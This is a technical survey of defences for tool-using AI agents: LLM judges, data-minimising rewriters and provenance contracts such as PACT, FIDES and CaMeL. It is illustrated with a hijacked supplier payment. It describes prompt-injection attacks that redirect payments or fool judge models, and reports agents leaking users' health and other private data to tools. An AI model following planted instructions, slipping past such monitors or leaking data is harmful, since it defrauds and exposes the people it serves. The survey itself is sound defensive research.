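Blocking every call that raises an alarm would disrupt a lot of ordinary work. If a task takes ten calls and the judge's errors are independent, about half of all legitimate tasks would have at least one call wrongly blocked. Holding the calls for a person to review would take 708 reviews to find nine misuses. At two minutes each, that is nearly 24 hours of work, and the reviewers would probably start approving calls without checking them properly. Logging the alarms interrupts nobody, but the money would already be gone by the time somebody read the log.

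It therefore makes sense to judge only the calls where misuse would do serious damage. If 500 of the 10,000 calls are payments and include all ten misuses, the same judge correctly flags 9 misuses and wrongly flags about 34 legitimate payments. About one flag in five is then correct, which could justify holding the flagged payments. Low-risk reads still only need to be logged. Automatic blocking suits cases where the agent can easily try something else, and MetaPermit helps the agent do so by explaining why it denied the call.

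A detector that raises no false alarms in testing can still raise many in production. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that Uber had run for more than ten months. The system examines whole tasks and sessions, but it collects their records hourly, so it mostly finds attacks after they have happened. On a benchmark whose tasks averaged 28.5 tool calls, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. In production, analysts labelled 49% of its alerts as false. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly Uber's own security tests.

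Attacks made up 14% of the benchmark, a far larger share than in ordinary work. Many of the false alerts were also by design, because ADR sends uncertain, complex sessions to an analyst. These figures don't measure the error rate for single calls, but they show that a system can do well on a benchmark and still raise many false alerts in use.

### What the judge reads and what it does when unsure

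An outsider can influence a judge only through text the judge reads. CASA's matcher reads very little, but its extraction stage reads the conversation and, by design, any earlier tool results, so a poisoned email could distort the extracted task. The extractor's instructions specify whose words count as the request, but the model may not follow them.

Ma and colleagues argue that retrieved text cannot affect MetaPermit's first two questions, because their answers depend only on the user's request. They tested MetaPermit on 95 harmful calls, alongside planted text that revealed the policy and asked for approving answers. The policy denied all 95, but the answer to the first question changed in the attacker's favour in two cases, and the answer to the second in one.

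One model call answers all five questions, and its input includes the tool results. This may explain those changes, though the model's answers also vary at random. A safer design would have a model answer the first two questions from the request alone.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) separates the two kinds of input more strictly. Before the agent starts work, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool schemas writes permissions for the task. Ordinary code then checks each call against these permissions. A second model, isolated from the agent, reviews only the calls for which no permission exists.

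The reviewer still reads the call's proposed arguments, and outsiders can influence those too. If the agent copies a phrase from a supplier's invoice into the payment's memo, the reviewer will read the supplier's words. Any reviewer that reads argument values has this weakness to some degree, but the software can limit it by withholding free text that the decision doesn't need.

The judge also needs a default for when it is unsure. Gecko accepts doubtful values, which is reasonable in a rehearsal because the real call comes later. MetaPermit denies a call if the model's answers are incomplete or invalid. It also denies a risky call when the request is ambiguous, and tells the agent to ask the user. A judge that checks payments should hold any call it is unsure about.

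A judge can also give different verdicts on the same call. Ma and colleagues put each of 50 decisions to a judge 20 times. A model that answered simply "allow" or "deny" gave the same verdict every time for only 32% of the decisions. MetaPermit did so for 42%, because its fixed policy kept some of the variation in the model's answers from changing the verdict. An agent that keeps repeating a refused call might therefore eventually have it allowed, so the enforcement point should store each refusal and apply it to identical calls in the same task.

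### Whether security can rest on a judge

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a judge that reads the same context as the agent can't reliably tell which words carry authority. Any label that marks a passage as trusted is itself text, so an attacker can imitate it. The judge therefore has to infer authority from the content, which an attacker can keep adjusting until the judge gets it wrong. Training can make these errors rarer but cannot rule them out.

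Bhattarai and Vu compare the problem with database injection, in which user input changes the meaning of a database command. Developers solved that by sending commands and data through separate channels, not by getting better at spotting suspicious input. Bhattarai and Vu want a similar solution for agents, with an enforcement point that runs only fixed code.

Bhattarai and Vu only sketch their proof, which assumes that every learned judge has some input that fools it. That assumption seems reasonable given the error rates above. They accept that judges can still reduce the number of successful attacks. They also concede that fixed boundaries can't prevent harm through permitted actions, since a user who is allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one.

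The counterargument is that fixed checks can't detect intent. The hijacked transfer passes all five of CASA's checks, and a rule that allows payments to every approved supplier would allow a payment to one the clerk didn't mean to pay. Uber's researchers found that simple checks work well for known patterns. A scanner that blocks passwords and keys in prompts was right about 206 of the 212 credentials it flagged. But the researchers report that such checks fail when an attack can be recognised only from what a tool does and why the agent is using it.

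Li, Cao and Xiao tested what each part contributes by removing parts of ToolFence. They used a set of attacks through tool results and memories, with Llama 3.3 70B running the agent:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| A judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
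| ToolFence without fixed checks on sensitive arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without the model that reviews uncovered calls | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |

The fixed argument checks provided much of the security. Removing the reviewing model hardly changed the number of successful attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks because the permissions written at the start left out steps that turned out to be necessary. A judge on every call also stopped most attacks, but took twice as long to run as the full system.

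Reading intent also reduces task completion when outside text legitimately determines what the agent should do. With the model Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit cut the attack success rate from 26.5% to zero, but task completion under attack fell from 62% to 50%. The loss was largest in open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. In shopping tasks, completion fell from 45% to 9%.

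The results favour running the fixed checks first and using the judge for calls those checks don't settle. A patient attacker can still persuade the judge to approve a harmful call. In tests, between 20 and 38% of attacks spread over many steps succeeded against ToolFence, depending on the model. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that instructions scattered across several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, which the reviewer may then approve. A judge's approval should therefore never release a payment that `check_payment` has held.

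## Removing data the receiving service does not need

A call can fit the task, go to the right recipient and still carry too much data. Suppose the agent pays the 4,800 euros to the account on file and writes this memo: "Invoice 2207. Sorry for the delay, our bookkeeper is on sick leave. Questions to her mobile," followed by her number. The supplier needs the invoice number to match the payment to its books, but it doesn't need to know about an employee's health.

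`check_payment` would allow this call, because none of its rules covers the memo. A stricter rule could block it, but then the supplier would go unpaid because of one unnecessary sentence. Deleting the sentence protects the bookkeeper and still lets the payment go through. European privacy law requires data minimisation, which means using only the personal data that a purpose needs.

After a call is blocked, the agent can try again and may still finish the task. But *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a typical guard returns only an error, which doesn't help the agent write a better call.

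### How ToolMinimize rewrites a call

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and rewrites outgoing calls. In the paper's main example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent puts the hospital's name and full address into the weather service's location field. The service needs only the city, and the hospital's name suggests that the user has cancer.

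ToolMinimize processes the call in four steps:

1. Classify: text patterns and lookup lists pick out sensitive items and sort them into ten categories, such as health, finances and location.
2. Score: a formula turns the items into a privacy cost, which the company can log even if it has switched rewriting off.
3. Analyse: the software works out from the schema which fields the tool needs. Developers can add notes, for example that the location only has to name a city. Without notes, required fields count as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary.
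4. Rewrite: the software removes the unnecessary items or makes them less specific.

The formula adds up a cost for every sensitive item in the call:

privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × lack of necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 for vague contextual hints to 4 for health data, financial data and direct identifiers such as phone numbers. Exposure is 0.2 for a tool on the user's device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data-protection contract and 1.0 for one without. Lack of necessity is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does.

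| Item in the weather call | Sensitivity | Exposure | Lack of necessity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital name | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Street address | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Postcode | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 10 |

ToolMinimize replaces the whole address with "New York, NY". The city is still location data, but the tool needs it, so the penalty falls from 10 to 0.

Making a value less precise in this way is called generalisation. The software can also remove an optional field, substitute an invented value in the right format (such as user@example.com), or truncate a value, for example by rounding map coordinates. If a rewrite fails, the software blocks the call by default.

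The score is better for comparing methods than for measuring harm. Li and Xu varied the weights 110 times, and the same method came out best each time. But adding up the items does not capture how much more a name and a diagnosis reveal together than separately. Three language models' ratings of the harm in 73 calls showed no useful correlation with the score, partly because the models rated most of the calls as serious.

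### How often agents send too much

Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal details. They ran each request once with standard instructions and once with instructions to minimise sensitive data. The table shows the share of calls that contained at least one unnecessary sensitive item.

| Model | Standard instructions | Privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
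| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

In one task, the user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, and all three models disclosed the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks" to the manager. The rates for ordinary work are probably lower, because Li and Xu chose requests that contained such details. All three models also date from 2024.

Newer models still send too much data. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on business workflows with a list of which facts each tool may receive. For example, a clinic's payment tool may receive the patient's insurance type but not the symptom. In 1,150 purpose-built workflows, the agents passed on between 16.5% and 28.6% of the facts that a tool should not have received, depending on the model. For support tickets, the figure was 51%. More than 80%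 of the free-text messages, descriptions and work notes contained at least one fact that the recipient should not have had.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 936 office tasks. Claude Opus 5 leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks when run in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4% when run in Google's agent framework. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the framework. These rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary work, because the researchers worded the tasks to tempt agents into leaking and kept only those on which another agent had leaked.

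Leaks are easy to overlook because the agent often still does what the user asked. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which an agent leaked information 87 times in 240 steps, and 67 of those leaks came in steps that it completed successfully. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents on 12 routine tasks without an attacker, and none was fully correct and fully safe in every task (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

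Privacy instructions appear to work better on some newer models, but they also reduce task completion. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested four 2026 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. On everyday tasks, the unprotected models sent 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about first. Privacy instructions cut this to 7% or less for every model, but average task completion fell from 97% to 75%. The models seem to have also left out data that the tools needed, which is a good reason to decide separately whether to send each value.

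### What rewriting achieved

Li and Xu tested ToolMinimize on 307 calls that three models produced in 90 scenarios. It lowered the privacy cost by 81.2 to 92.0%, depending on the model, with a median delay of 1.77 milliseconds.

All the rewritten calls were valid and kept the data marked as necessary. But when Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios on simulated services, only 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests, and ToolMinimize had removed addresses that the tool needed.

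They also compared rewriting with blocking in 60 simulated scenarios. Blocking every call that would send highly sensitive data to an outside service left a usable call in only 3% of scenarios, while rewriting left one in every scenario. The remaining loss of privacy was similar, at 0.47 with blocking and 0.59 with rewriting. The 3% is extreme because nearly every scenario contained highly sensitive data.

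The reported reductions in privacy cost count only the items that the classifier detected. Anything it misses is sent unchanged, so the true reduction is smaller. The classifier found 43.5% of direct identifiers and about 70% of locations, its best category. Adding a statistical model that recognises names raised the figure for direct identifiers to 73.9% and added 26 milliseconds to each call.

### Facts that patterns miss

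Many companies already use data-loss prevention, software that scans outgoing content for sensitive data and blocks or masks it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes how a payments company uses such a system to check requests to outside AI models. Depending on the use case, the system blocks the request, masks the data, or replaces the data with realistic stand-ins and restores the originals in the reply. It detects sensitive data using patterns and a model that reads the surrounding text. Its designers say that it reduces exposure but does not guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out.

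Patterns work best on data with a recognisable shape, such as a card number. "Memorial Sloan Kettering" looks like any other place name. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports how much a detector based on patterns and name recognition found before tuning:

| Type of data | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Names, addresses and similar values | 85.0% |
| Formatted values, such as account numbers | 65.1% |
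| Facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis | 36.0% |

The detector also found only 39.2% of formatted values in the arguments of tool calls, compared with 85.3% in the ordinary prose of messages between agents. A company that relies on a scanner built for emails should therefore test it separately on its agents' calls. A language model did much better on facts that depend on meaning, finding 39 of 40 in a small sample.

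ToolMinimize can recognise the hospital because it has a list of sensitive facilities, so it would presumably miss a small clinic that is not on the list. The stage that handles such implied facts added only 4 detections to the 460 that pattern matching and name recognition had already made.

A recipient can sometimes infer a secret from several values that don't reveal it individually. If a meeting invitation lists an employment lawyer among the attendees, an employee may guess that the company is about to dismiss them. Staab and colleagues warn that filters have trouble with such cases because the message never states the sensitive fact. Before the agent sends a message, their system uses a language model to predict what each recipient could infer from it.

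### Rewriting the payment memo

The memo about the bookkeeper contains two sensitive items, her sick leave and her mobile number, each with a sensitivity of 4. If the company has a data-protection contract with the bank, the exposure is 0.8 and the privacy cost is (4 + 4) × 0.8 = 6.4. Cutting the memo to "Invoice 2207" reduces it to 0. (The formula considers only the service that runs the tool, so it ignores the fact that the supplier reads the memo too.)

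Whether ToolMinimize would produce that memo depends on the schema. If the memo is optional and has no developer's note, the software deletes the whole field, and the supplier may not know which invoice the payment covers. If the memo is required, everything in it counts as necessary, so the call scores zero even though it includes the sick leave. A developer could add a note that the field needs only an invoice number. A template that software fills in from the company's records is simpler for a field this predictable.

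The rewriter must not change the supplier, account, amount or currency. ToolMinimize classifies account numbers as sensitive financial data, and one of its operations replaces sensitive values with invented ones. An invented account number could pass schema validation and belong to a stranger. `check_payment` should therefore run on the rewritten call, just before it goes to the bank.

Rewriting can also conflict with other checks. CASA compares the outgoing arguments with those the model wrote, so it would treat a shortened memo as tampering unless the memo was shortened after that comparison. The software should tell the agent what it changed. Otherwise the agent may wrongly tell the clerk that it explained the delay to the supplier.

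### Where rewriting fails

Free text is hardest to minimise when the tool requires it. An email needs a body, so ToolMinimize's basic version treats everything in it as necessary and gives the email a privacy cost of zero, even if it mentions the user's "recent job loss". Li and Xu offer an optional check in which a language model decides whether each detected item is essential to the task. This check raised the reduction in privacy cost on the 307 calls to between 85.1% and 95.6%. However, the check adds about 800 milliseconds per call, and the model can misjudge what the task needs.

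A rewrite can also change the meaning. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) describes rewriting rules that omit a required item, generalise too far or keep an unsafe detail. If software changed "severe nut allergy" to "dietary preference" in a catering order, somebody could become seriously ill. A rewrite that changes too little can leave private information exposed. In a test for *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, a model changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "a pending legal matter", and the detector still counted this as a disclosure.

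When the software can't tell whether a value is necessary, it can ask the user. Fu and Fu's ArguShield sends a value only if it has a known source, the task needs it and the receiving tool is allowed to have it. It removes values that fail these tests, except that it asks the user about those that might be useful but lack permission, such as a phone number from the user's stored profile. On everyday tasks, ArguShield cut the share of values wrongly sent without asking from 84% to 9%, and task completion stayed at 97%.

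That completion rate assumes that the user approves every request. It fell to 93% when a simulated user refused them all. ArguShield asked about roughly one value in five, so there is a risk here too that users will approve requests without thinking. Most of its remaining errors were cautious, with 43% withholding too much and 39% asking unnecessary questions. The other 18% sent too much.

Removing unneeded data from a call limits what the recipient learns, but it doesn't check that the recipient is the right one. For example, if account 9043 belongs to a thief, a payment with the memo "Invoice 2207" still sends the thief 4,800 euros, even though the memo reveals nothing about the bookkeeper.

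## Tracing the source of each value in a call

`check_payment` can hold the payment to 9043 because the company keeps a register of correct accounts. Many other values, such as the recipient of an email or the folder for a file, have no such register. For those, a check can look at where the value came from. The agent should send an email to an address the user supplied, but not to one supplied by a stranger's message, even though both may look normal.

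Agents do mix up these sources. In a banking test from *GreyZone* (2026), an outsider submits an invoice with a note meant to redirect the payment to someone called Alice. In one run, the assistant chose Alice as the payee and asked the user to confirm, leaving the user to spot the change. *PROVISO* (2026) describes a case in which a guard model missed a similar switch. The user asked for an extra payment to Spotify, but text planted in a past transaction supplied a different account, and the guard model let the agent redirect a scheduled payment to that account.

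### Why one decision per call fails

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it must not determine who receives it. A rule that trusts or distrusts the whole call can't express that difference.

Fan and colleagues prove this for what they call a flat monitor. A flat monitor labels each tool either high or low. It blocks a call if the tool's label is high and any argument falls below a set level of trust, and it allows every other call. The proof compares two uses of the tool `send_email(recipient, body)`:

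| Case | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the user | the web page | allow |
| Hostile | the web page | the web page | block |

If the tool's label is high, the monitor blocks both emails, including the summary the user wanted sent, because both bodies come from the web page. If the label is low, the monitor allows both emails, and the attacker receives the hostile one. These are the only two labels, so every flat monitor gets at least one case wrong. A monitor with a separate rule for each argument can get both right by requiring the recipient to come from the user and accepting any source for the body.

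The theorem rules out only monitors that ignore which argument the untrusted text reached, but developers do write rules that ignore this. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces an experimental security module with an example tool that writes files. The tool refuses a call if either the file path or the text comes from an untrusted source. This rule would stop a user from saving a summary of a web page, even in a folder the user chose.

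### Information-flow control

Microsoft's module uses information-flow control, a method from the 1970s. Software labels data, keeps the labels when programs copy or combine the data, and checks them before an action.

The module comes from FIDES, a research system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels data for integrity and confidentiality. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that has read one email that only Alex and Priya may read and another that only Alex and Marco may read. Only Alex may read a text based on both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco without a person's approval.

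FIDES enforces two main rules. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, needs trusted inputs, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. If the main model read everything, these rules would soon stop most work, because one untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The main model sees only a name such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. When it needs information from a variable, a separate model with no tools reads the text and answers, sometimes with only a yes or no. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker little room for instructions, but a false "yes" could still do damage, for example if the question is whether a supplier has changed banks.

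*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL, another design from 2025, also keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write that CaMeL draws up a plan before the agent reads any outside content. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system labels the program's inputs by origin and checks each tool call against a policy as the program runs. CaMeL tracks values through a program written in advance, while FIDES tracks labels through the messages, variables and calls of an agent that plans as it goes.

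Fan and colleagues treat both systems as making one decision per call, which slightly understates what FIDES can do. Costa and colleagues explain that FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while letting the text depend on a web search. Microsoft also shows a tool call in which one argument has its own label. Fan and colleagues contribute a general scheme for deciding which arguments need which sources.

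### How PACT checks each argument

Their system is called PACT, short for Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts. A contract describes what each argument of a tool does and how trustworthy its value must be. PACT sorts arguments into six roles:

| Role | What the argument does | Examples | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | determines where the action goes | recipient, account, web address | USER |
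| Command | determines what the tool executes | shell command, database change | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | gives access | password, API key | TRUSTED |
| Content | carries text | message body, report | EXTERNAL |
| Selector | picks out an object | record number, filter | depends on the tool |
| Control | changes how the tool behaves | overwrite setting, test mode | depends on the tool |

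Targets, commands and credentials are authority-bearing arguments because they decide where an action goes or what software runs. An argument's name doesn't always reveal its role. A field called `query` is content in a search tool, but it may be a command in a tool that changes a database.

While the agent works, every value carries its provenance, a record of where it came from. The record contains the value's sources, a trust level and any obligations, which are checks that remain to be done. From highest to lowest, the trust levels are:

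- TRUSTED, for constants and for sources that the company vouches for
- USER, for what the user wrote
- TOOL_OUTPUT, for structured results from internal tools
- EXTERNAL, for web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services

When the agent combines values A and B, PACT merges their records:

sources = sources of A ∪ sources of B

trust = min(trust of A, trust of B)

obligations = obligations of A ∪ obligations of B

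For example, a payment memo might combine the clerk's words "March order" with an invoice number from an email. The memo's sources are then the clerk and the email, and its trust level is EXTERNAL because mixing an untrusted value with a trusted one never raises the untrusted value's trust level.

Just before a tool runs, PACT checks each argument against the contract. The value must have at least the required trust level, none of its sources may be forbidden for that argument, and no obligation may remain open. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the whole call.

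The list of forbidden sources catches untrusted text that has passed through a more trusted tool. Suppose an agent has an internal tool summarise a web page, then writes the summary into a configuration file. PACT takes the level of a tool's output from the tool's specification, so the summary may get the level TOOL_OUTPUT. But PACT also keeps the web page on record as one of the summary's sources, so it can still block the call. Losing that record would be provenance laundering. When Fan and colleagues turned off the tracking of past sources in a controlled test, PACT stopped 80% of attacks instead of all of them.

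Some tasks need a value from an untrusted source. PACT can make an exception if a trusted procedure, such as a program that compares the value with company records, issues a certificate. The certificate specifies:

1. the failed requirement that it excuses
2. the procedure that issued it
3. the argument roles for which it is valid
4. the highest trust level it can give the value

The value keeps its original sources, and the procedure becomes an additional source. The certificate covers only one role, so a certificate for an invoice amount wouldn't let the agent use the same text as a recipient.

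A company doesn't have to describe every argument at once. At PACT's coarsest setting, every argument in a call needs the level TRUSTED. The next setting applies one threshold to all arguments of similar tools, and the finer settings add roles and then certificates. In tests with correct provenance, PACT allowed 8.3% of legitimate tasks at the coarsest setting, 58.3% with one threshold and 100% with roles. It blocked every attack at all settings.

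### A contract for create_payment

PACT's automatic rules would treat the account as a target and require the level USER. That seems too low for payments, because a clerk who believed the fraudulent email might paste the new account number into the request. A safer contract requires a source that the company vouches for:

```
create_payment
    supplier_id   selector   USER or higher
    account       target     TRUSTED
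    amount        control    USER or higher,
                             or a purchase-order certificate
    currency      control    USER or higher,
                             or a purchase-order certificate
    memo          content    any source
```

The company must also set trust levels for the tools that supply these values. Bank details from the supplier register get TRUSTED, while invoices and emails get EXTERNAL.

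The amount is the difficult case. If the clerk writes "4,800 euros", the amount has the level USER. But if the clerk writes only "pay the open invoice", the agent copies the amount from a document that the supplier wrote. Rejecting every such amount would stop most invoice payments, while accepting them all would let a supplier charge any sum.

A purchase-order match offers a way out. If the open-order rule from `check_payment` finds a match, the code issues a certificate:

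```
excuses:     trust level below USER
issued by:   match_purchase_order
valid for:   control arguments
raises to:   USER
```

A similar certificate covers the currency. The code should read the orders directly from the company's own system, without relying on a language model that has read the invoice.

Suppose the clerk gives the supplier's number and asks the agent to pay the open invoice. The two payments then compare as follows:

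| Argument | Payment to 1127 | Payment to 9043 |
|---|---|---|
| supplier_id | from the clerk, USER: passes | from the clerk, USER: passes |
| account | from the register, TRUSTED: passes | from the email, EXTERNAL: fails |
| amount | from the invoice, EXTERNAL, raised to USER by the certificate: passes | the same: passes |
| currency | from the invoice, EXTERNAL, raised to USER by the certificate: passes | the same: passes |
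| memo | from the email, EXTERNAL: passes | from the email, EXTERNAL: passes |
| Decision | allow | block |

PACT blocks the payment without anyone having to work out whether the email is honest. Once an employee has confirmed a genuine change and updated the register, the agent can get the new number from there. For this check to work on an account number retrieved from the agent's memory, the number's original source would need to be stored with it.

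`check_payment` reaches the same decision on both payments, and looking up a value in the register is more reliable than tracing it through a model. The contract helps when an outsider gets the agent to use a value that is valid but wrong for the task. Suppose an outsider's email leads the agent to pay a different approved supplier that also has an open order. `check_payment` allows the payment because the account matches the register and the order covers the amount, but the contract blocks it because the supplier number came from the email.

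The contract would miss the first instalments in the earlier example because they go to the right supplier and match an open order. Stopping them still requires a running total or a judge.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 user tasks include paying a bill and booking a hotel. *AgentDojo* combines these tasks with 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker, to make 629 test cases.

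Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Ordinary code measures utility and the attack success rate by checking the agent's answer and the simulated accounts, mailboxes and files, so there is no model judge for planted text to mislead. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one of the benchmark's flaws, a case in which the planted text overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay. The agent can't finish the task even if it ignores the attack, which distorts measurements of utility under attack.

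Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Excluding cases they thought AgentDojo had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. In the banking tasks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% without policies but only 37.5% with them. FIDES raised that to 52.5% by hiding untrusted data in variables. Many of the remaining failures were by design, because the tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file.

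Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios in which they supplied the correct source of every value. PACT allowed all nine legitimate calls and blocked all eight attacks. Their simplified version of CaMeL also blocked every attack, but it wrongly blocked six legitimate calls. Their simplified version of FIDES wrongly blocked three legitimate calls and missed five attacks. Because the scenarios were designed around the difference between arguments, PACT's perfect score mostly confirms that its rule works as the theorem predicts.

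On AgentDojo, PACT had to infer roles and sources automatically. The table shows the results for the three models Fan and colleagues call their strongest. Each cell gives the share of user tasks completed, then the share of attacks resisted.

| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% / 96.3% | 50.5% / 96.3% | 29.9% / 100% | 38.1% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% / 96.3% | 48.5% / 96.3% | 28.9% / 100% | 42.3% / 100% |
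| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% / 88.9% | 55.7% / 88.9% | 30.9% / 100% | 46.4% / 100% |

PACT resisted every attack and completed 38.1 to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. It still completed fewer tasks than an agent with no defence.

PACT's perfect security score is only a small improvement, because the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks that Fan and colleagues counted per model. PACT stopped one more attack on each Qwen model in the table and three more on GPT-4o-mini. The choice of models is also puzzling, because a fourth model, Qwen-plus, completed 60.8% of tasks without a defence, more than any of the three. The paper is inconsistent about PACT's security on Qwen-plus and the weaker Qwen-turbo, giving 96.3% in the text and 100% in the results table.

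PACT's lead over CaMeL is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues measured a utility of 48% for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, far above the 30.9% that Fan and colleagues report and slightly above PACT's 46.4%. The two teams may have set up CaMeL or the benchmark differently.

Stronger attacks and newer models give a harder test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, present a system that tracks sources and checks the effects of each call against permissions derived from the user's request. They tested it in October 2026 with Qwen-3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures below are for the group of AgentDojo attacks that did worst damage to each defence, with the models in that order:

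| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0%, 99.8%, 100% | 62.6%, 75.7%, 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3%, 28.1%, 36.1% | 35.1%, 60.0%, 57.0% |
| PACE | 0%, 5.1%, 8.1% | 59.7%, 75.3%, 72.1% |

Agents using PACE had nearly the same utility as undefended agents. But the version Li and colleagues tested can restore calls that the source check has blocked, which makes it more permissive than the version their strongest guarantees cover. They did not include PACT in the comparison, so these figures don't show how well it would work against the same attacks.

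Some of the lost utility comes from tasks that a strict source rule is bound to block. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay the bill in a text file, which means taking the payee from the file. *Agent-Sentry* gives a similar example of an electricity bill whose account number and amount both come from a file. It allows the payment because the user asked for it and the file contains only a plain bill, but a fraudulent bill could look just as plain. A company with a supplier register can reasonably refuse such payments. Somebody paying a household bill may have no better source for the account number, so asking them to confirm the payee would make more sense.

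Fan and colleagues also ran PACT for seven days on 15 tools. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. Writing the contracts took 75 minutes, and the checks took well under a millisecond. These results are encouraging for routine work, but 13 attacks are too few to show how well PACT would resist a determined attacker.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem assumes that the contracts are correct and that PACT has the correct source for every value. In practice, software has to infer both. PACT first looks for an exact match between a value and the user's words, a trusted constant or an earlier tool result. It then looks for simple transformations of known values. If the source is still unclear, PACT gives authority-bearing arguments a low trust level and uses a language model to infer the source of other arguments.

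On 20 real tools, this process assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly. If errors were independent, PACT would trace all five arguments of `create_payment` correctly in only about 28% of calls. The true figure is probably higher, because an account number copied exactly is easier to trace than a summary. Many errors also cause PACT to block a legitimate call, which is inconvenient but safe.

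Errors are dangerous when they give a value too much trust. If somebody marks the mailbox tool as TRUSTED because it belongs to the company, account 9043 also becomes trusted, and PACT allows the payment. Fan and colleagues call this kind of error the most important remaining risk. Microsoft warns that its module treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label the tool that supplies it. For a payment agent, treating such data as untrusted by default would be much safer.

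Systematic mistakes in the roles are also worse than random ones. With some extra safety rules switched on, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks when Fan and colleagues mislabelled half the roles at random. When they labelled every target as content, it stopped only 40%. People should therefore review the roles of recipients, accounts and other targets by hand, even if software drafts the rest of the contract.

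Permitted text can still be harmful even when its labels are correct. An agent may be allowed to fill the body of an email to the boss with text from a web page, and that text may contain a lie or a link to a fraudulent site. In a broader safety benchmark, PACT blocked 90.1% of cases involving loss of property but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation. Similarly, if the supplier uses an agent to read incoming payments, the payment memo could contain instructions for that agent, so the agent should treat the memo as untrusted.

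The theorem also doesn't address whether the agent should make the call at all. A planted email might lead the agent to delete the supplier's record using the number the clerk provided, or to pay the invoice twice, and every argument could still have an acceptable source. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds on PACT by requiring separate permission for choosing the tool and for making the call. The permission to make a call is tied to that exact action and works only once, so the agent can't reuse it for a second payment. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no call got through without the required permissions, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks.

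Santos-Grueiro also counts anything that influenced the choice of a value as a source of that value. If the clerk gives only a supplier's name and the agent has to find the number, a planted email could lead the agent to look up the wrong supplier. The number and account would then come from the register, so a check that covered only where the text was copied from would accept both.

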